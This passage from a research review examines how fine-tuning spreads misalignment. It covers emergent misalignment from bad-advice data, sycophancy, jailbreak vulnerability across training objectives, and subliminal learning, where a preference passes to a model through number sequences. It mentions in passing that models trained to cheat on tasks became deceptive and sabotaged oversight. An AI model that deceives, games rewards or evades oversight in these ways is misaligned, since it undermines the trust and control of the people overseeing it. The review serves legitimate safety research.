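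Dropping answers can also change how much each question counts toward the rate. If fine-tuning garbles a model's answers to technical questions but not to personal ones, the filtered rate will mostly reflect the personal questions, while the original model's rate reflects both. Comparing the two models question by question avoids this. Refusals cause a similar problem in *Conditional misalignment*, because they receive no alignment score and drop out of the calculation. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives harmful answers to 10 of the others, its rate of harmful answers would be 20% instead of 10%.

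The size of an effect also depends on the alignment threshold. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how a further round of training changed the misalignment rate in 75 runs. The rate fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points with the threshold at 20 and 6.7 points with the threshold at 40. The direction was consistent, with the rate falling in more than 96% of runs at every threshold.

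Comparing models that start with different rates requires a further adjustment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides each change by one minus the original model's rate, so a rise from 10% to 28% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 60%. In log odds, the first rise is about three times as large as the second. A ranking of models by how easily they become misaligned could therefore depend on which scale is used.

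### How broad the change is

One reader of the researchers' post announcing the model organisms disputed that either experiment showed broad misalignment. GPT-4o's 20% misalignment rate came from a small set of questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. The reader noted that the rate was 5.7% on their larger, preregistered set, about the same as the jailbroken model's 5.2%. The newer datasets gave higher rates, but they also resembled the test much more closely, because both the training data and the test consisted of people asking for advice in ordinary English. The reader concluded that misalignment spreads weakly from code to conversation, and strongly only between topics within open-ended advice.

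The researchers replied that the dispute was over the meaning of "broad". They defined a domain by its subject, so they saw a large step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband. They also pointed to work at OpenAI in which training a model to cheat on tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The reader still thought "bad advice" was a narrower category than one covering both insecure code and incitement to murder.

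Later experiments support part of the objection. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training data in a different format while keeping its content. In one example, bad advice about donating blood became a computer function that gave the same wrong answer. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format than with the advice format. Format therefore matters a great deal, but a substantial effect remained when the training data looked nothing like the test questions. The effect was also weaker for prompts that the original model represented as less similar to the training data.

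*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a report on a student project, separates three kinds of change. A model trained on risky financial advice might:

- give risky advice when someone asks about finance
- bring up risky investments when someone asks an open question, such as what it wishes for
- become hostile to people in general

The students count only general hostility as emergent misalignment, but the standard judge counts all three. They trained Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets and found apparent misalignment with the standard judge. For example, a model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to look only for general misalignment, the rates fell, but traces remained for the finance and fiction datasets on some types of question.

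Betley replied that his team had written its judge instructions for its own models and had told the judge to ignore irrelevant code. He thought the distinction mattered more for comparing how strong emergent misalignment is in different models than for deciding whether it exists, because one model might bring up its training subject more often than another.

Differences in response length between datasets can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect with financial advice, then trained the misaligned model on safe advice. Just 40 examples seemed to restore its behaviour, and further training on bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again, so the apparent resistance had come from the difference in length.

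### Why the change doesn't stay narrow

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports the model-organisms group's test of how easily this happens. It is an early account of the work that became *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary training on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

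Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. General misalignment still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded with a KL penalty on other subjects. In simplified form, the loss was

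L = L_medical + λ · KL_other

L_medical is the usual supervised loss on the bad medical advice. KL_other is the KL divergence between the model in training and the original model on advice in other fields, such as finance, where the researchers want no change. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

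When the penalty was too weak, some models only appeared to have learned the narrow behaviour. They gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. Training had taught them the general behaviour, but too weakly for it to show at the original scale. Anyone with a LoRA adapter can run the same check by raising γ.

The group then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a single trained vector added to the model's internal state. They made three measurements:

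- **Efficiency:** They scaled each solution to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller size.
- **Stability:** They mixed random noise into the trained weights. The narrow solution deteriorated faster in every form.
- **Reversion:** They removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training. The model became generally misaligned.

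Soligo and colleagues add that the general solution has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its original training data.

The lower loss is partly expected, because the narrow models were trained with an extra penalty, which can't improve the best achievable loss on the medical data. Reversion is weaker evidence for the same reason, since removing the penalty lets the model move towards a lower loss. The noise test is more informative because the penalty doesn't guarantee that a narrow solution will be fragile.

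In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the general solution might fit better because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions before giving bad advice, and even rare failures can add a lot to the average loss. Suppose the general model gives every training token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model that gives 95% of tokens a probability of 0.6 and the other 5% a probability of 0.001 does better on most tokens, but its average loss is 0.83.

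A reader doubted this explanation because language models recognise medical text well and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming hostile in general. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model may learn the equivalent of that instruction more easily than a version with a condition attached. The researcher had not yet tested the idea about recognition failures.

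### Training for warmth

Training data that most developers would consider harmless can also have unexpected effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, using LoRA for the four open models and OpenAI's service for GPT-4o.

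The warm models' error rate rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question.

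The researchers also trained cold versions of two of the models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, on the same conversations, with direct and emotionally neutral replies. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were lower than the warm versions' in every condition. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself make a model less reliable.

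However, the cold version was trained towards the opposite trait, so it is not a neutral control. It sometimes made fewer errors than the original model, so the gap between warm and cold may reflect both harm from warmth and a benefit from coldness. Training on the original replies, or on paraphrases that are equally warm, would separate the two effects. The other three models had no cold version for comparison.

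Other checks make some simpler explanations unlikely. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B dropped 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. A system prompt asking untuned models to be warm also increased errors, though by a smaller amount and less consistently.

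### Six ways to train on similar data

The training objective can matter as well as the data. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained LoRA adapters with six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Besides supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a KL penalty, they tested:

- **ORPO:** supervised training with an added term that favours the better answer over the worse one
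- **Inoculation prompting:** some training prompts explicitly ask for undesirable behaviour, so that the model learns to show it only on request
- **Conditional fine-tuning:** a marker at the start of each prompt tells the model whether to give a safe or unsafe answer

The researchers measured how often five jailbreak prompts got a harmful answer. With up to 50,000 tokens of training data, the training objectives gave similar results. From 200,000 tokens upward, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made Llama 3.1 8B increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO limited the increase. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%.

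The differences between objectives are less clear when averaged over all attacks and amounts of data. On mathematics, ORPO still had the lowest success rate (6.8%), but the KL penalty had the highest (11.5%), above plain supervised fine-tuning (8.5%). On the other three datasets, all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping intervals. The KL penalty's advantage therefore seems to depend on the attack and the amount of training.

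Vennemeyer and colleagues also used a questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting increased agreement with these traits at 400,000 tokens and above. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no statistically significant change, but it would take an equivalence test to show that they prevent the increase.

The objectives did not use exactly the same text, although the researchers describe the data as fixed. DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers marked as worse, which supervised fine-tuning did not. Those answers can't fully explain ORPO's robustness, since DPO used them too and its models still became more vulnerable.

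### Training one value and measuring others

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues took preference pairs from four existing collections and used a language model to list the values that each answer expressed, such as honesty or humour. For each of 15 values, they selected the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as better. They then trained rank-4 adapters with DPO on eight models and looked for values in 6,360 answers on political topics.

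Models trained for one value often expressed related values too. Those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, those trained for empathy expressed understanding, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. All the trained models used more validating language. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse harmful requests more often, while training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did.

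In these results, the trained models had both an adapter and a system prompt telling them to express the value, and the comparison models had neither. The average rates for the trained value show how much of the change the prompt could explain.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Adapter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 assistant | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
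| Mistral assistant | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| Mistral before assistant training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |

In the assistant models, the adapter added only 1 to 2 points without the prompt and 3 to 6 points with it, so the side effects in these models may come mostly from the prompt. Comparing prompted models with and without the adapter would show what the training changed. In the Mistral model without assistant training, by contrast, the prompt had almost no effect without the adapter.

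The value measurements are also uncertain. The same language model selected the training pairs and scored the final answers, so its mistakes could affect both. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its labels for violence but only 38% of its labels for empathy.

### What an adapter's label predicts

People who share adapters usually label them by intended purpose, such as "instruction-tuned". In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) tested whether such labels predict what improves. An instruction-tuned adapter raised a model's score on a numeric benchmark from 0.133 to 0.632. An adapter trained for numeric reasoning raised it only to 0.309.

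The instruction-tuned adapter made the model slightly worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 0.250 to 0.143. These scores match 7 and 4 correct out of 28, so the fall may reflect a change on very few prompts. The numeric gain is much larger, but it might partly reflect answers in a format that the scoring program could read more easily. Zou raises this possibility but does not test it.

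The mismatch appeared in most other settings. Over five training seeds on Qwen3-8B, the numeric gain exceeded the IFEval gain by 0.51 on average, but a single run on Qwen2.5-7B with different adapter settings gave a difference of −0.04. The result also depended on the test, as the instruction-tuned adapter did improve scores on FollowBench, which defines instruction-following differently.

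## Predicting change outside the training domain from change inside it

In most of these experiments, researchers learned how far a change had spread only by testing for it. If the change inside the training domain predicted the change outside it, a developer could estimate side effects without testing every subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models under many settings and found that the rate of unsafe answers on one subject closely tracked the rate on another.

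### From counts to a straight line

The method comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on images like their training data with their accuracy on images from other sources. Plotted against each other after a transformation, the two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line. Changing the model's size, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the same line.

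Mukherjee and colleagues replaced accuracy with the elicitation rate:

1. Put n questions from one domain to a fine-tuned model and count the k answers that show the behaviour.
2. Calculate a corrected rate, p = (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which can never be exactly 0 or 1.
3. Convert it to z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the same function as in the Thurstonian model. This is the probit transform.
4. Do the same for a second domain, and fit z_out = α + β·z_in across all the training runs.

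The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to change. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Without the correction, a model that gave no unsafe answers would have a z of minus infinity. With it, zero unsafe answers gives a z of −2.89 on the 256 medical questions and −2.52 on the 85 questions about social life, a difference due only to the number of questions.

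*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes conditions under which the line is exact. Suppose a model with skill s correctly classifies an image of difficulty t with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's average accuracy is Φ( (s − μ)/√(1 + σ²) ), so z_in = (s − μ)/√(1 + σ²). A second set of images, with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, gives a similar expression for z_out. Eliminating s leaves

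z_out = (μ − μ′)/√(1 + σ′²) + z_in · √(1 + σ²)/√(1 + σ′²)

which is a straight line. For unsafe advice, s would be the strength of the learned tendency and t the extent to which a question discourages an unsafe answer. A slope below 1 would then mean that the outside questions vary more in how strongly they discourage unsafe answers. However, the derivation assumes that a single tendency governs both domains, which is what the experiments are supposed to find out. A good fit doesn't prove it either, because *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that trends can look straight on this scale under more general conditions.

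Suppose α = −0.3 and β = 0.6 for some pair of domains. The table shows the predictions from this line and from a shallower one with the same α.

| Rate inside the domain | z_in | Predicted outside, β = 0.6 | Predicted outside, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 84% | 1 | 62% | 54% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 82% | 70% |

The shallower line predicts less spread when the model has learned the behaviour well, but more when the rate inside the training domain is low. The slope alone therefore doesn't show which of two training methods spreads a behaviour further. The line predicts the behaviour's rate outside the domain, so to get the shift, a researcher has to subtract the base model's or a neutral adapter's rate there.

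### The training sweep

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two behaviours. For unsafe advice, they trained models on bad answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports, using data from the model organisms of emergent misalignment. They tested each model on the other training subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. For sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sport. This gave ten pairs of training and test domains for unsafe advice and eight for sycophancy.

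The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from the others. The researchers varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² on all five. On the larger Qwen model, they also varied:

- the number of training examples, from 2,048 to 6,144
- the number of epochs, from 1 to 3
- the batch size, from 8 to 64
- the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero), from 0 to 0.1

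The researchers compared LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 with full-parameter training. A judge model classified each answer as showing the behaviour, not showing it, or incoherent. They dropped any test in which at least 25% of the answers were incoherent.

In all 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, a single line fitted to all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in z_out (R² ≥ 0.9). Changing most training settings only moved models along the line. In the larger Qwen model, switching between LoRA and full-parameter training changed the slope by at most 0.13, as did varying the weight decay. A developer who lowers the learning rate to limit unsafe answers outside medicine should therefore expect the model to learn less of the medical behaviour as well.

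*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) seems to contradict this. Stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in 71% of cases, while the models kept 93% of their task performance on average. The two results may be compatible, because task performance is not the same measure as the rate of unsafe answers inside the training domain. A model may learn its task almost fully before the harmful tendency becomes strong inside or outside that domain.

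### How well the line predicts a new model

The pooled R² of 0.9 overstates how well the line predicts, because the researchers calculated it on the same runs they used to fit the line. The wide range of learning rates also inflates it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, training barely changes a model, so the runs extend from almost no learning to very strong learning. Any two behaviours that both increase with training would be highly correlated over such a range.

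Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, fitting each line to four models and using it to predict the fifth model's outside rates from its inside rates. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, so the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average would have.

The typical errors were almost the same, at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy, although sycophancy looks much easier to predict from those two medians. The medians can differ this much because R² depends on how much the outside rates vary as well as on the size of the errors. An error of 10 points is small enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 80%, but too large to detect many of the preference shifts in earlier sections. Models were also about as sycophantic outside the training domain as inside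 it, so a researcher could probably have predicted the outside sycophancy rates well by assuming that the two were equal.

OLMo was the clearest exception. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four. With cooking as the test domain, predicting OLMo's results from the line fitted to the other models gave an R² of −6.81 and a typical error of 14.3 points. The listed settings include only one training seed, so chance variation between runs could explain part of these differences.

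In image classifiers, accuracy inside the training domain does not always predict accuracy outside it. On one set of tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one, even though averaging over ten training runs should have removed most of the noise. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship between the two accuracies is curved in datasets where irrelevant features happen to predict the label. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that with noisy labels and many irrelevant features, the relationship can reverse, so that better accuracy inside the domain goes with worse accuracy outside. Fine-tuning data for language models also contain features of this kind, such as the length or confidence of the answers.

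### Updating only some of the layers

The slope did depend on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. When they trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers had a lower slope than the first three in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In the larger Qwen model, training only the last three layers typically gave a slope 0.28 lower than training every layer, a larger difference than LoRA or weight decay made.

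Depth had no such effect on sycophancy. The line was nearly the same for the first and last layers, with about equal rates inside and outside the domain.

A lower slope doesn't always mean less spread, so the researchers also compared runs directly. They matched 302 runs that trained the first layers with 302 that trained the last layers, pairing runs whose inside rates were within two points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave a lower outside rate 63% of the time, with a median difference of only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both models had inside rates of at least 50%, it gave a lower outside rate 94% of the time, with a median difference of 28 points. Training only the last layers therefore helps mainly when the model has learned the unsafe behaviour well. About three-quarters of the matched pairs come from the larger Qwen model, so there is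 less evidence for the other four models.

Restricting training to later layers may also limit changes that a developer wants. When the researchers taught Qwen to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, this restriction again gave shallower slopes, so improvement on the original test carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages.

It is unclear why depth matters. The researchers also applied steering vectors one layer at a time. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a vector most easily produces unsafe advice are therefore not the layers where training spreads it most.

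Other constraints on training can change how change inside the training domain relates to change outside it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged a model from strengthening a small set of internal features linked to misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without reducing performance on the training task, but the misalignment returned when training continued long enough.

### What the rates measure

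The height of the line depends heavily on the judge, so a line fitted with one judge can't predict rates scored by another. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY with the scoring rule from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Their own judge had classified 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while the older rule classified 4.3% as misaligned. Both methods gave approximately straight lines, and in both, training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first.

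The researchers compared models trained on bad medical advice with neutral controls trained on good medical advice. On DIY questions, the two groups differed by 34 to 96 points under the researchers' own judge, but by no more than 10 points under the older rule. Most of what carried over was therefore unsafe advice rather than the more extreme misalignment that the older rule detects.

The outside domains are also fairly close to the training data, because every unsafe-advice test asks for advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) varied the subject and the task separately, training LoRA adapters on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport in which the model gave advice, tutored, criticised or summarised. Misalignment varied less between subjects than between tasks, and was usually strongest when the test used the same task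 as the training data. A line that relates medical advice to DIY advice might therefore overestimate the harm in summaries. Each pair of domains needs its own line in any case, and calibrating it takes many fine-tuned models tested in both domains.

### Persona effects that don't carry over between models

Forced choices allow a stricter test of whether a relationship found in one model holds in another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied persona prompts, which ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They varied 57 attributes one at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how each change shifted the model's log odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They did this for seven models, before and after general post-training.

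The simplest prediction is that training multiplies the effect of every attribute by the same number. The researchers compared this with using a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of question. They fitted both versions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. In OLMo 3, the separate multipliers reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. The improvement is small but statistically significant, so training had changed some persona effects more than others, and these differences carried over to new questions.

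Multipliers taken from another model were much less useful. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 combinations of source and target model. Even after they adjusted the overall strength to suit the target, the borrowed pattern predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of the 42, and significantly worse in 29. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses but gave no significant gains. The researchers describe the effects as predictable but not portable, and warn that a borrowed pattern can appear to work when the success comes from adjusting it to the target model's data.

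These results don't contradict the probit line. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted how much of one behaviour appears in a second domain, whereas Zhou and colleagues predicted differences among many attributes. A general increase in strength may carry over between models even if the detailed pattern does not. A category profile is closer to what Zhou and colleagues predicted, because it matters which categories moved as well as how far the model moved overall.

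Prompt wording also matters. When the researchers reworded the prompts, multipliers fitted to the new wording did better than the rescaled old ones in all six models tested. A single multiplier described DPO much better than the supervised stage before it. Mukherjee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so adapters trained with DPO may need separate lines.

### Applying the method to category preferences

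A researcher could apply the same procedure to forced choices by training many adapters to prefer spreadsheets to emotional support, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and the seed. A plot would show each adapter's preference on the trained pair on the horizontal axis and its preference on an untrained pair, such as logic against comfort media, on the vertical axis. Log odds could replace probits, since the two scales fit about equally well for image classifiers. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives R² values of 0.998 for log odds and 0.996 for probits on one standard dataset. With exact letter probabilities, the correction for counts of zero is unnecessary.

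Each adapter would need a neutral counterpart trained with the same settings. Five learning rates, three dataset sizes and four seeds make 60 adapters for each kind of data, or 180 for liking, disliking and neutral stories. A ten-category profile has one trained pair of categories and 44 untrained pairs, and each untrained pair needs its own fitted line.

Once those tests exist, measuring a new adapter's profile directly is easier than predicting it. The slope would still be useful for comparing datasets, because it separates how broadly a preference spreads from how strongly the adapter learned it. It should be compared with slopes from other training data, since some categories may shift easily whatever the model learns. *Steering Geometry* (2026) makes a similar correction when measuring how steering towards one value affects others.

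A single straight line may not predict change outside the training domain for both directions of training. In *Story Imprinting*, the effect spread unevenly from spreadsheets to logic tasks, and a straight line through the neutral result would fit it badly. This result comes from only one training setting, so it can't establish the shape of the relationship.

No published study appears to have fitted such a line to forced choices between categories, though two come close. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer a higher probability than a harmless one, using about 100 pairs of answers per domain. After supervised training on medical data, the rate rose from 16% to 57% for medicine and from 15% to 42% for law. After DPO, it was 69% for medicine and 70% for law. The study comes close because it measures a choice between two answers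 before and after training, but two training runs per dataset are too few to test a line.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covered far more categories in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured changes in 66 values using scenarios with two possible actions. They also tried to predict, before training, which values would move together. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted this, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal states when it acted on each value reached 0.45, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for such a symmetric measure. Internal-state similarity predicts which preferences are likely to shift, but not how far an untrained preference will move for a given change in the trained one.

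## Whether results from adapters hold for full fine-tuning

Most experiments described so far used LoRA adapters, but a developer preparing a model for release may update all of its weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar lines for the two methods, using training data that openly showed the unsafe behaviour. The methods can differ much more when the data contain only a faint trace of a preference.

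### A preference hidden in numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preference from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers.
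3. A filter discards any answer containing anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student often named the teacher's animal. The effect was strong and consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained with rank-8 adapters, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect was largely absent when teacher and student had different base models.

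*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so we can't tell from the GPT results whether the effect depends on adapters. The same uncertainty applies to the GPT-4.1 results in *Story Imprinting*.

Numbers can carry a preference because the system prompt slightly shifts how often the teacher writes each one. A student with the same original weights can match those shifts by changing internally in much the same way as the prompt changed the teacher. To test how much of the signal lies in the frequencies alone, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models,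 so most of the signal in OLMo must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how each number depends on the ones before it.

### The case that adapters cause it

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B for 16 animals, varying the adapter's rank. They generated 10,000 sequences per dataset, usually made six datasets for each condition, and sampled 100 answers to each of 50 questions. The table shows results for four of the animals, as the percentage of answers naming the teacher's animal.

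| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Where transfer occurred, it generally rose with adapter rank and then fell, though the rank that produced the most transfer depended on the animal. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning. Results for favourite bands and trees were noisier but followed a broadly similar pattern, with some exceptions. Gemma 3 4B also showed subliminal learning, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost none. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. In their view, at some ranks the adapter matches the teacher's numbers by learning the preference entangled with them, even though it could have learned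 the numbers directly.

Several trained models named the animal less often than the untrained model. At rank 128, for example, the rate of naming cats fell from 9.5% to 1.4%. Training on numbers may itself cause such drops. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by measuring transfer against neutral students, which were trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal.

The choice of dataset also affected the results more than the training seed did. Retraining on the same 10,000 sequences would therefore underestimate how much the results vary, so a study of this effect also needs to regenerate its data.

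Transfer also tended to be strongest when the system prompt was the same in training and testing. Qwen2.5 has a default prompt that identifies it as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues also tried an empty prompt and one that identifies the model as ChatGPT. For wolves, these are the highest percentages at any rank from 2 to 256:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
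|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.6 | 19.9 | 19.1 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 13.3 | 97.9 |

After training with either of the other prompts, the ChatGPT prompt produced "wolf" between 15% and 20% of the time at every rank, so it seems to make that answer more common by itself. The 19.9% and 19.1% in the last column are therefore probably not due to transfer. Comparing them with the untrained model's 8.9% would have suggested a shift that the training did not cause.

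Matching prompts did not guarantee transfer, since students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named cats at most 1.3% of the time. The prompt also did not have to stay in the same place. For owls, moving the Qwen text from the system prompt to the user's message at test time raised the highest rate from 21% to 58%.

The researchers switched the adapter on and off at individual words to find where the effect arose. Most of the effect remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen", and very little remained when it was active at every other word.

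### Learning rate and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank and set α equal to the rank, which makes the scaling constant γ equal to 1. The product BA is a sum of r terms, so at the same learning rate a higher-rank adapter changes the model faster. Their lowest-rank adapters may simply have trained too slowly. Keeping α fixed avoids most of this problem, because γ then shrinks as the rank grows. Schulman explains that this makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank.

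Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in transfer across ranks when all ranks shared a learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

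That gap narrowed with more data, which suggests that subliminal learning isn't specific to adapters. With 500,000 different sequences, the cat preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on a million sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, a student named owls 86% of the time. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. High-rank students showed less transfer after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than after two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of capacity can memorise a small dataset, but that learning the teacher's general tendency is simpler when the dataset is large.

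A constraint other than low rank also increased transfer. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 examples never named cats, but it named them 78% of the time when training included a penalty that pulled the adapter's weights towards zero.

This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty kept bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects, but their penalty directly discouraged changes to answers on those subjects. A penalty on the weights favours a small or simple change, whichever answers it affects, and a new favourite animal may be a simple change.

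The KL constraint in DPO can also strengthen transfer. Feng and colleagues selected the pairs from existing preference datasets for which an owl-loving system prompt most increased a model's preference for the better answer. Students trained on these pairs mentioned owls more in their stories. Raising β, the strength of the constraint, from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the effect, but raising it further to 0.64 reversed some or all of the gain.

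Other studies found transfer with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues saw it in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports it for teachers that get their preference from a steering vector instead of a system prompt. When Feng and colleagues repeated that experiment with 10,000 sequences, full fine-tuning transferred less than LoRA for owls and cats and about as much for dogs. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal learning only under low-rank training. That study used prompted teachers and 10,000 examples, so the amount of data may explain its result.

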